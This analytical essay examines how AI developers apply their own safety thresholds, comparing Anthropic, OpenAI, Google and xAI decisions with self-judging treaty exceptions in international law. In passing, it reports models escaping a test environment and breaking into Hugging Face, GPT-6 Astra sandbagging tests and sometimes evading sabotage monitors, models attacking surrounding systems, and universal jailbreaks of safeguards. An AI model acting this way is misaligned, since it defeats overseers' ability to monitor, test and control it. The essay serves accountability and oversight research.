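A reviewer who decided the whole question afresh would have judged Anthropic's February decision more favorably than one who examined only its reasons. Poor reasoning matters even when the decision is correct, because a company will use the same method again on a stronger model, and a survey that happened to be right about Opus 4.6 might not be reliable next time. The months of uneventful public use that reassured METR came mostly after the decision, and this later evidence cannot show that Anthropic had good grounds on 10 February. For the same reason, the ICJ did not let France justify its unexplained refusal by supplying reasons two years later.

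The August decision depends mostly on what the company must conclude when it is uncertain whether the threshold has been crossed. When the best estimate is about two and the range runs from 1.3 to 3, honest people can decide either way, so a review for good faith will accept either answer. If Anthropic had been required to treat the threshold as crossed unless it could rule that out, it would have had to find in August that the threshold was crossed. Google and OpenAI have applied such a rule to some biological and cyber risks, but Anthropic's policy has no such rule for automated research.

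That rule could in practice lower the threshold well below two. The top of METR's range is about one and a half times its central estimate, so if later estimates were equally uncertain, Anthropic could rule out a doubling only when its best estimate was below about 1.3. A threshold that low seems acceptable for an early warning that mainly calls for more security, more monitoring and an outside review. It would be harder to justify if the consequence were a long pause.

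### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic announced its positive determination in the documents for its stock market listing. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it several times. Zinner traced how the passages about acceleration changed.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Original filing | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
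| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened to it in the past; it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Report on Claude Mythos 5.2 | It did not consider that this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had determined that it had met the threshold |

METR published both documents on 5 November, between the two amendments. Outside scrutiny may have helped, given this timing, but Anthropic had already written that it might soon meet the threshold and had its own forecasts. Anthropic also removed the filing's statement that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

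Anthropic explained that it had based the new determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. This makes the wording of 2 November look odd. If expecting a doubling is enough to meet the threshold, a company that thinks it will soon see one has already met it. Anthropic wrote only that it "may" soon see one, but suspecting a doubling is only slightly different from expecting it.

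As Zinner points out, the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true. Anthropic's report that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing its researchers addressed the condition about what a model can do, while the determination concerned the pace of progress across models. Using forecasts to judge that pace is reasonable, because benchmark results show how fast research was going when the company built the models, and a developer that waited for them would notice the acceleration late.

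The four steps of the treaty test give a mixed result. A reviewer could confirm that the policy allows a determination based on expectations, and METR's estimate makes this one easily plausible. But Anthropic gave very little explanation. It did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, so a reader cannot tell what changed between August and November. Anthropic wrote that it was continuing to assess the data and would publish more.

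Anthropic made the announcement in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, which is a curious place for something so important. Zinner found nothing about it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page two days later. Anthropic likely used the filing because American investors can sue over a registration statement that contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact, whereas its scaling policy is voluntary. A great deal of money was also involved, as the amendment describes an offering of 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total.

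Reviewers of self-judged decisions usually worry that a party has found in its own favour. Anthropic's finding that it had crossed the threshold brought it new duties, but was not purely against its interest, because a company selling shares may gain by telling investors that its research is speeding up. The finding fits Karnofsky's argument that a developer will more readily admit crossing a threshold when the consequences are less severe. This one case is weak support, though, because the evidence of acceleration had also become much stronger.

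### What the determination requires of Anthropic

Anthropic wrote in the November filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy does not require a halt. The determination mostly meant that the policy now called for immediate action on plans the company was already pursuing, such as security research and logging AI development.

The clearest new duty would be to obtain an outside review. The policy did not require one after the negative finding in August. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested one but did not, as Mowshowitz noted at the time, and METR did its review under a separate arrangement. Anthropic must now obtain a full external review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. The reviewers would see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and Anthropic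 would ask them to publish their comments within 30 days.

It is unclear whether this duty has begun, because it depends on a model having crossed the threshold. In November, Anthropic concluded that the company had met the threshold because of models it did not yet have. The day before, it had written that its newest model had not crossed it. On a literal reading, no existing model is highly capable, and the next risk report would not need a full review.

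Elsewhere in the policy, Anthropic lists risk reports "subject to external review" among the measures it plans at this threshold, without mentioning redactions or any particular model, which supports requiring a review. But according to a footnote, the list only summarises commitments made in other sections and adds nothing to them, which supports the literal reading. The better interpretation is probably that the duty applies, because Anthropic states in the policy that the threshold is intended to reflect the definition of a highly capable model. Delaying review until a model had visibly doubled the pace would also defeat the purpose of letting Anthropic act on its expectations.

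The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's commitment to delay development if it is clearly the only developer that has, or is about to have, a highly capable model. A determination based on future models seems to bring Anthropic close to that situation, depending on how soon it expects those models. Anthropic would still have to decide whether its lead was clear.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, can settle these questions, at least at first. Anthropic's next risk report is due by mid-February 2027.

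## Disputed and cautious decisions at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic

METR could check Anthropic's decisions on automated research against private evidence, but critics of other decisions have mostly had to rely on what the companies published. The Midas Project, the watchdog group Gallagher writes for, has raised four such disputes since August 2025, two with OpenAI and one each with xAI and Google. In two other cases, Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 tightened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. All six cases concern how a developer used one or more of its six powers, which range from defining a threshold to amending the text.

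### xAI's coding model and the 50 per cent limit

xAI adopted its limit of 50 per cent dishonesty on the MASK benchmark in August 2025. One week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI replied that the limit did not apply because it had built the model for coding.

In this case, xAI used its power to interpret the rule. xAI did not contest the score in its reply, so the only dispute is which models the limit covers. Gallagher describes the rule as covering any model xAI deploys, with no exception for coding models. xAI could easily have written an exception, since it almost certainly knew when it adopted the rule that a coding model was a week from release.

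xAI's argument would be stronger if the limit existed to protect people who ask a chatbot for facts. But xAI uses it as a safeguard against losing control of a model. Coding models often work as agents, running commands and changing files with little supervision, and the person in charge depends on the model's account of what it has done. Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater in such uses, so the purpose of the rule supports applying it to Grok Code Fast 1.

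xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49 per cent, just within the limit. That is compliance, and a narrow pass is not evidence of manipulation. Still, a company that chooses its own test settings can move a score by a few points much more easily than by twenty, so a result this close is worth repeating outside the company.

### Google and the upgraded Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend longer reasoning about hard problems. On 12 February 2026, Google released an upgrade that scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of symbolic reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. In its framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

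The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published any. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said its additional safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

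Google used its discretion over which tests to run, including whether to run new ones at all. Its original answer does not fit the commitment, which depends on how much an update improves performance rather than on the underlying model. A score 2.7 times as high is hard to call immaterial, although success at abstract puzzles is only indirect evidence about weapons or cyberattacks. Google had also separately assessed an earlier Deep Think, based on Gemini 2.5, and at first could not rule out that the model had reached a CBRN threshold.

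The additional evaluations are a much better defence. The wording Gallagher quotes commits Google to evaluate, not to publish, so Google kept the promise if it ran suitable tests before the launch. But "safety evaluations" could mean tests for the severe dangers in the framework or routine checks for harmful replies, and Google gave the Midas Project no results that would show which kind it ran.

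The accusation about the underlying model is more serious because it concerns Google's honesty. If Deep Think was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's original answer was false, and people had used a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited the previous model's evaluation. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because Google could have been finishing the two products separately. Google's deployment records would show which model was running.

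### GPT-5.3-Codex and the words "in conjunction with"

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published test results for a new coding model in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cyber capability. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the High threshold but could not rule this out. The model was the first to reach the scores OpenAI had set in advance on all three of its cyber tests. In one test, it completed attacks on 12 of 15 simulated networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

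Irregular, an outside security lab, calls the High rating "a conservative deployment posture". Its *Model Evaluation* describes the model as "materially similar" to its predecessors, and the model did not complete any of the lab's long, multi-stage scenarios.

The dispute is about what the rating required. For a model rated High in cyber capability, OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use the model, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale use inside the company. Misalignment safeguards protect against a model acting against its developer's wishes, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself elsewhere. OpenAI put the misuse safeguards in place but not the misalignment safeguards.

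*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework, and so also California's SB 53. OpenAI had already responded in a note in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, which said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require misalignment safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. It judged that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI therefore used its power both to interpret the framework and to make a determination under that interpretation.

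#### What the framework's text supports

The framework's entry on High cyber capability does use the words "in conjunction with", but in the column explaining the risk that a model able to hack and to act alone for long periods could disable the systems OpenAI uses to monitor it. The next column sets out the required safeguards and does not mention autonomy.

OpenAI's reading has some support. If the danger arises only when the two abilities occur together, requiring protection only then makes sense. In a separate table, OpenAI also lists a misalignment report as its planned response to long-range autonomy, which suggests that it connected the two from the start.

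Three features of the text count against that reading:

- OpenAI wrote other conditions into the safeguards column, such as "for external deployment". It could have added autonomy in the same way. The ICJ reasoned similarly when it compared the 1956 treaty with the GATT and noticed that the words "it considers" were missing.
- The separate table already calls for a misalignment report when a model combines long-range autonomy with a High capability of any kind. If the cyber entry applied only to autonomous models, it would add little.
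- "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of the arguments OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are sufficient. The framework therefore expects OpenAI to make this argument in a safeguards report, where its Safety Advisory Group has to assess it. OpenAI instead used the argument to show that it did not need such a report.

The critics' reading of the text is better than OpenAI's. Calvin, of Encode, went slightly too far in writing that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me", because a reader could in good faith interpret it as OpenAI does.

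The timing also counts against OpenAI, which announced the clarification in the document that accompanied the affected model. The clarification removed a duty to have misalignment safeguards that OpenAI would have had on the more natural reading. By contrast, Anthropic's clarification of its research threshold in April made its duties apply sooner. In OpenAI's favour, it has applied its reading consistently since. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the need for safeguards on internal use to that model's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously".

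#### Whether the model lacked autonomy

Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, the evidence for its determination is thin. OpenAI admits that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the advisory group, had confirmed the result. Yet in the same system card, OpenAI wrote that the cyber tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still producing new findings after tens of hours of work.

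OpenAI also treated similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It could not rule out that the model could automate a cyber operation from start to finish. That ability is very close to long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it, and OpenAI's own example of such autonomy is a cyberattack. Yet OpenAI applied the safeguards for cyber capability because it was uncertain, and did not apply those for autonomy because it lacked evidence. Irregular's finding that the model went off course in multi-stage attacks supports OpenAI's decision on autonomy, but it would equally have supported rating the model's cyber capability below High.

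The difference may be partly due to who would face the restrictions. The High rating mainly affected customers. OpenAI now monitored their requests and required some of them to verify their identity. According to *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, OpenAI at first offered the model only inside its own Codex product and not through its API, which other companies use to build on its models, though it is unclear whether the rating was the reason. A finding of long-range autonomy would have restricted OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI already monitored their use of Codex, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use.

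OpenAI also had to judge whether its misuse safeguards were sufficient. Testers it recruited spent 1,375 hours attacking one layer and found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards as a whole still reduced the risk sufficiently, partly because it could detect and ban people who succeeded. California's attorney general, whose office enforces SB 53, would not confirm or deny an investigation.

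### The missing risk tiers

In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI sorted models into three tiers of risk for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the Midas Project's complaint about this. According to the article, OpenAI had promised to give every new model a tier in each category.

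The framework's actual wording is weaker. Under it, OpenAI estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", reviews the tiers when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. OpenAI does not expressly promise to publish a tier for each model. It set no tiers for harmful manipulation, the framework's fourth category, so it had none to publish for that category. OpenAI told Forlini it was confident it had complied with the law, and pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, which it had used to assess the models.

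The omission hardly matters for cyberattacks, because the highest tier uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. Anyone who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical can work out its tier. The middle CBRN tier matches the older High threshold for biological and chemical weapons just as closely.

The Preparedness Framework has no category equivalent to loss of control, apart from its thresholds for AI self-improvement. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. A model in the middle tier performs complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can "reliably evade detection", including by people or systems that monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

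OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra reported that the model, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught. It also reported that Astra could "sometimes" evade OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. "Sometimes" is less than "reliably", so Astra may belong in either the lowest or the middle tier. Developers usually give outsiders a conclusion with too little evidence, but here OpenAI gave them useful evidence without saying which tier applied. By 29 September, OpenAI had added several corrections and appendices to its system card for Astra, but the change log does not mention risk tiers.

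OpenAI either did not use its power to make a determination or did not publish the result. It could defend this by saying that tiers for loss of control were not yet "practicable", a reason the framework allows. It has not publicly given that reason, though one sentence in the system card would have been enough.

### Anthropic's stronger safeguards in May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, it activated its ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its CBRN threshold. It had been able to rule this out for earlier models. It had not concluded that Opus 4 had definitely crossed the threshold, but its policy at the time required it to treat a model as having done so unless it could show otherwise. The finding was therefore cautious, and it also followed the policy.

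Anthropic accepted tighter security for the model's weights and filters to stop the model from helping with weapons. These are real burdens, but Anthropic had already built the protections, and the filters covered a narrow range of subjects that few customers need. The finding did not visibly delay the release, because Anthropic activated the safeguards the same day. Anthropic had also amended the security standard eight days earlier, which may have made compliance easier.

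The activation is therefore modest evidence of good faith. Anthropic resolved an uncertain question against itself when it could have claimed the evidence was insufficient. But it did so once its safeguards were ready, and the case does not show what it would have decided if they had been six months from completion.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It made the announcement within about a day of reaching that conclusion. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolated testing environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring all agentic uses of Astra.

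The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified a standard for the safeguards, but OpenAI paused only part of the work. OpenAI could argue that "cannot rule out" did not trigger the halt, or that it had specified the standard by listing new controls, which would have ended the required halt almost immediately. A critic could reply that a list in a blog post is not a standard, so OpenAI had to halt all further development. The text supports either view, and OpenAI did not say which it took.

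OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and its announcements in early September mention no new version. OpenAI had not promised this update, but it would have been most useful before the first Critical model existed.

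#### What the caution cost

On 18 August, OpenAI described several costs:

- It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold.
- Monitoring used extra computing power equal to roughly 20 per cent of the power spent running the monitored models.
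- A significant number of Astra tests and training runs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems.

Only some of these measures followed from the finding about Astra. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to an incident in July, when other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The finding on 7 August led OpenAI to add monitoring of all Astra's work with tools, and it applied its strictest security to Astra because of the model's status. An embarrassing break-in would have pushed any company towards caution, so only these additional measures are good evidence of how OpenAI responds to its own thresholds.

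On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI tried it on 20 newer ones, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer. The additional testing strengthened OpenAI's provisional finding, whereas Google withdrew its provisional finding on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after more testing.

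OpenAI released Astra two days later, 27 days after the original announcement, with limits on access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August. The highest rating in the framework therefore delayed parts of Astra's development and release by some weeks, and required computing power and engineering work. That burden was much greater than any visible burden on Anthropic in 2025, but far smaller than that of an indefinite halt.

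The short delay was possible because OpenAI also judged its own safeguards and found them sufficient, with some good evidence. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, and monitoring that reasoning is one of the safeguards. A developer can thus judge a model's capability strictly and its safeguards more leniently, and the judgement on safeguards permits the release.

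OpenAI may also recover some of the cost. Later in August, it asked California to require monitoring and stronger security during development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, said such rules could become a "moat" against smaller competitors, which find the expense harder to absorb. He added that the protections might still be necessary. The precaution could be sincere even if OpenAI benefits commercially, but the benefit makes it weaker evidence that OpenAI would accept a loss with nothing in return.

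### Which cases good-faith review would catch

| Case | Kind of case | Main power used | Likely result of good-faith review |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok Code Fast 1 | Breach of an objective element | Interpreting the text | Caught |
| Google, Deep Think | Contested interpretation, possibly with a false statement | Choosing the tests | Caught only if internal records contradict Google |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Contested interpretation | Interpreting the text; making the determination | Depends on who interprets the text; reasons on autonomy faulted |
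| OpenAI, missing tiers | Omission | Making the determination | Faulted for giving no reasons on loss of control |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Precaution | Making the determination | Passes |
| OpenAI, Astra | Precaution | Making the determination; judging the safeguards | Finding passes; partial pause needs an explanation |

xAI would lose for much the same reason as the United States did over steel. A reviewer would not need to decide whether xAI was sincere about coding models, because the limit is a number and the score was above it.

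The result for GPT-5.3-Codex depends on who interprets OpenAI's framework. A reviewer who followed the WTO panels, which interpret the security exception themselves, would interpret OpenAI's safeguards column independently and would probably find a breach, without finding that OpenAI was dishonest. A reviewer who also deferred to OpenAI on what its framework means would probably accept the company's interpretation, since it has some basis in the text. The framework does not specify who decides such questions of wording.

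On autonomy, the reviewer could use the questions Judge Keith asked about the Borrel file. OpenAI did not take the obvious alternative of writing the safeguards report and arguing in it that the model lacked autonomy. It also applied different rules to uncertainty about hacking and uncertainty about autonomy, without explaining why. The reviewer could find both faults in OpenAI's public documents.

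France's unexplained refusal in the Borrel case is the closest parallel to the missing tiers. A reviewer could accept that OpenAI had good reasons for not assigning a tier for loss of control and still fault it for not giving them. The parallel is imperfect because France had an express duty to give reasons for a refusal, while OpenAI promised only to publish "details".

The two precautionary findings show that developers sometimes decide uncertain questions against themselves. But they are not a fair sample, because companies announce when they are being cautious and often give only a few lines in a long system card to a finding that a model has not crossed a threshold. Good-faith review would be most useful for these negative findings, particularly when a positive finding would have delayed a release for months.

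## Whether the treaty record carries over to AI developers

Someone who wants outsiders to check AI developers' decisions could use the treaty record to argue as follows:

1. A party that judges its own case usually gains from one of the possible answers.
2. As the stakes rise, such a party stretches its discretion.
3. Even light outside review catches some of this.
4. AI developers are in the position that states were in.
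5. Outsiders should therefore review developers' threshold determinations.

The argument depends most on how closely developers resemble states. The conclusion also requires that review do no more harm than it prevents, which the argument does not show.

### What the judging party gains

A state invokes an exception to escape a duty. A developer has a similar incentive to find that a model falls below a threshold, because it then avoids the safeguards or delay that crossing the threshold would require. Anthropic cited this incentive when it dropped its pause commitment, according to GovAI.

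Developers gain more from some findings than from others. A positive finding on automated research now places a fairly small burden on Anthropic, and the company announced one while preparing to sell shares. Developers also have reason not to clear a model that might later hurt people, because victims may sue and customers may leave. But no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so a developer bears only part of the risk it takes. The premise is therefore strongest for negative findings that spare a developer a heavy burden.

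### Whether discretion stretches as the stakes rise

The treaty evidence for this premise is mixed. If Alford is right, governments rarely invoked the trade exception for seventy years, out of fear, respect for the rule or self-interest. It is also not clear that they made doubtful claims when the stakes were highest, since Sweden used the exception to protect shoemakers. Schill and Briese make the more modest claim that a self-judging clause may tempt a state, once a dispute has begun, to use its discretion in ways the parties had not anticipated.

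Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that AI developers would discard scaling policies "once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing providers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety promises that reduced their returns. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment nineteen months later. OpenAI, however, accepted some weeks of delay when it rated Astra Critical, even though it had a great deal to lose by waiting.

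It is safer to say that self-judging parties sometimes stretch their discretion and that outsiders cannot tell in advance when they will. That justifies a precaution, but we cannot use it to predict what any particular developer will do.

### What a handful of rulings can show

Light review has caught some failures, most clearly when the WTO panel found no security reason for Saudi Arabia's refusal to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. Reviewers have upheld three self-judged security decisions and rejected three, if the four complaints about American steel and aluminium tariffs count as one. But this even split cannot show how often states abuse self-judging clauses overall.

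Suppose that governments had made 100 such decisions. Two very different worlds would produce the same six rulings:

| | Few invalid decisions | Many invalid decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid decisions | 4 | 50 |
| Share of these that reach a ruling | 75% | 6% |
| **Rulings against the state** | **3** | **3** |
| Valid decisions | 96 | 50 |
| Share of these that reach a ruling | about 3% | 6% |
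| **Rulings for the state** | **3** | **3** |

In the world with few invalid decisions, other governments are good at spotting them and seldom sue over valid ones. In the world with many, they sue more or less at random. Someone who saw only the rulings could not tell the two worlds apart, even though the share of invalid decisions is more than twelve times as high in the second. The example also makes the share easier to infer than it would be in practice, because it assumes that reviewers never make mistakes and that the total number of decisions is known.

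The real cases include only decisions that another government chose to challenge. Governments prefer to bring cases they expect to win, which makes invalid decisions look more common than they are. But a small country may not dare to sue a large trading partner even when its case is strong, which hides some invalid decisions. Ukraine and Qatar had less to lose because their relations with the countries they sued had already broken down. Nobody knows which of the two effects is larger. The American losses also show that an invalid decision is not necessarily dishonest.

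Conclusions from so few cases can also become outdated quickly. Alford wrote in his post for Wolters Kluwer that state practice suggested no court could review the trade exception. That was a fair reading of the practice at the time, but a panel reviewed the exception in 2019.

There is even less evidence on developers, and much of it comes from one watchdog group's complaints and the developers' own announcements. Nobody outside the companies knows how many threshold determinations they have made, especially about models they use only internally. The known cases can show that developers sometimes misapply their rules and that outsiders sometimes notice, but not whether either is common.

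### How developers differ from states

A government that stretches a trade exception gives its partners an excuse to do the same to its exporters, as the American agriculture official warned in 1951. A developer has no treaty partner to retaliate against it. Its competitors may copy it, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks can free a developer from some of its duties when a competitor is careless. Employees, customers and journalists can still punish a developer, but only if they find out what it did. Developers therefore need outside review more than states do.

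A state has to invoke a treaty exception against someone. Ukraine knew about Russia's restrictions because its lorries could not get through, and it could then ask Russia to justify them. A developer that decides a model has not crossed a threshold carries on as planned, and if the model is for internal use, outsiders may not know it exists. Even a published finding may leave them little to contest if the commitment is as vague as many that Stelling and colleagues examined. Review is therefore more necessary but also harder, because a reviewer who waits for complaints will miss most findings that a threshold has not been crossed.

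A state that dislikes a reviewer's interpretation needs its treaty partners' consent to change the text, but a developer can reword its framework on its own. A reviewer would therefore have less effect on a developer than a panel has on a state, unless the reviewer examined amendments as well as threshold determinations.

If the WTO panel wrongly upheld Russia's restrictions, Ukrainian exporters lost money that could in principle be repaid. But no later ruling can repair the damage if a developer wrongly clears a model that then helps someone start a pandemic. Outsiders would therefore have to examine the most dangerous cases before the developer acts. The treaty record offers little guidance on this kind of advance review, because courts and panels usually ruled years after the state's decision.

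The panel in Russia's case could rely on public knowledge of the conflict in Ukraine. But an AI developer may hold the only copies of its test results and forecasts, and outsiders cannot test a model it has not released. A reviewer without access to the model and these records would be in the position of the ICJ in the Borrel case, where the court never saw the file.

Governments can argue that security decisions belong to those who answer to the public for the country's defence, and no international court can force them to open their intelligence files. An AI developer has no such responsibility, and the country where it operates can pass a law requiring it to open its records. In these respects, review is easier to justify and enforce for a company than for a state.

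Most of these differences strengthen the case for reviewing developers. But silence, secrecy and easy amendment mean that light review would probably catch less at a developer than it has among states. Developers face fewer restraints than states did, and outsiders see less of what they do, so the premise that developers are in the position states were in is too simple.

### Whether a one-sided public promise can bind

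States negotiate treaties with each other, while a developer writes its framework alone and addresses it to the public. But international law also has a rule about promises a state makes on its own, which comes from a dispute over nuclear tests.

France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia in every year but one from 1966 to 1972. Australia and New Zealand sued in May 1973. France replied that the ICJ had no jurisdiction and did not appear. About six weeks after the suits were filed, the court issued an interim order that France avoid tests that caused fallout on Australian territory. In Australia's case, the ICJ (1974) recorded that Australia had since reported two more series of tests. The interim order shows that a court can act quickly against a danger, but France did not comply with it.

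In June 1974, France announced that it would soon be ready to test nuclear weapons underground. Its embassy told New Zealand that the coming atmospheric tests would be the last "in the normal course of events". New Zealand saw this phrase as an escape clause, because France might later decide that events had not been normal. France's president and ministers then repeated the promise in public without the qualification. When someone at a press conference in October pointed out that the defence minister had omitted it, he agreed.

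New Zealand had told the court that it wanted France to stop the tests, not to pay compensation. In December 1974, the ICJ (1974) held by nine votes to six that New Zealand's claim no longer had any object, because France had bound itself to stop. The court reasoned that a public promise binds a state that intends to be bound, even if nobody accepts the promise or gives anything in return. It also refused to assume that France had kept "an arbitrary power of reconsideration".

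This went further than ordinary contract law. Common-law courts, Thomas Franck explained in *Word Made Law* (1975), usually look for an exchange of promises or for someone who relied on the promise. Australia and New Zealand had neither promised anything in return nor relied on the French statements, which they had argued were inconclusive. Franck still welcomed the rule, because states that cannot believe each other's announcements may miscalculate disastrously. He also thought the judges were avoiding a confrontation with France, which might have ignored a ruling against it.

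Later decisions show that the rule is narrow. In 1995, France announced eight more tests in the South Pacific, this time underground. New Zealand went back to the court, which dismissed its request by twelve votes to three because France had promised only to stop testing in the atmosphere. In a dissent summarised in the ICJ's *Request for an Examination of the Situation* (1995), Judge Weeramantry objected that New Zealand was complaining of the same radioactive contamination as before. The International Law Commission's Guiding Principles (2006) require "clear and specific terms" and resolve doubts about a promise's scope in favour of the state that made it.

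Expressing willingness to negotiate is not enough to create a legal obligation either. Chile had repeatedly said it was willing to discuss giving landlocked Bolivia an outlet to the sea, and Bolivia argued that this obliged Chile to negotiate. The ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 October 2018* (2018) reports that the judges rejected this argument, by twelve votes to three, because Chile had expressed willingness rather than undertaken a legal obligation. They added that a series of such statements could not create an obligation if none did so individually.

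#### How Anthropic's pause commitment would fare

Anthropic's former commitment to pause was public and fairly specific, so it would partly meet these tests if they applied to companies. A commenter on Karnofsky's post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. This is some evidence that Anthropic meant to be bound, although employees' informal remarks carry less weight than a president's public statements.

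However, Anthropic calls its policy a "voluntary framework" and says it always intended the policy to be a "living document". It wrote those words in the version that dropped the commitment, so they are weak evidence of what it intended in 2023. But it had amended the policy three times before that version, and readers knew the text could change.

The Commission's principles also forbid a state to revoke a binding promise arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on what the promise says about revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have changed fundamentally. Anthropic cited competition, which is hard to call a fundamental change because the company already had competitors when it made the promise. Reliance is harder to judge. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks how far the company broke its promises and how far it had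 benefited from other people's reactions to them. Someone who took a job at Anthropic because of the pause commitment would have relied on it, unlike someone who merely approved of it.

These rules would sometimes favour developers over their critics. OpenAI could defend its narrow reading of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex by citing the principle that doubts about a promise favour the party that made it. Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry resemble Chile's expressions of willingness more than France's promise.

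The *Nuclear Tests* rule creates no legal duty for companies. The Commission's principles cover only states, and only states can be parties to cases at the ICJ. The court based the rule on the need for trust between states, which have no common legislature. A company is subject to domestic law, including contract and securities law and statutes such as SB 53, and any legal duty to keep its promises has to come from that law. The cases support only the analogy that a promise can be a serious commitment even though nobody bargained for it. The lack of a treaty partner therefore does not by itself reduce a safety framework to a statement of intent.

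### The case for self-judgement

Developers usually know their own models best. Gallagher, a critic of self-judgement, accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting them lead, because they had the deepest technical understanding and conventional regulation could not keep pace. This is a good reason for developers to run the tests and make the initial decision, but a weaker one for giving them the last word, since outsiders with enough access can also find mistakes. METR, for example, found faults in Anthropic's employee survey once it could see the details.

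Speed is a stronger argument for letting developers judge themselves. OpenAI announced its finding on Astra within about a day, whereas the WTO panel ruled on Russia's 2016 restrictions in 2019. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal to require the US government's AI testing centre to evaluate models before each release. The centre could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have force only if the centre had enough staff and tools to meet its deadlines. Without the deadline, a slow reviewer would delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

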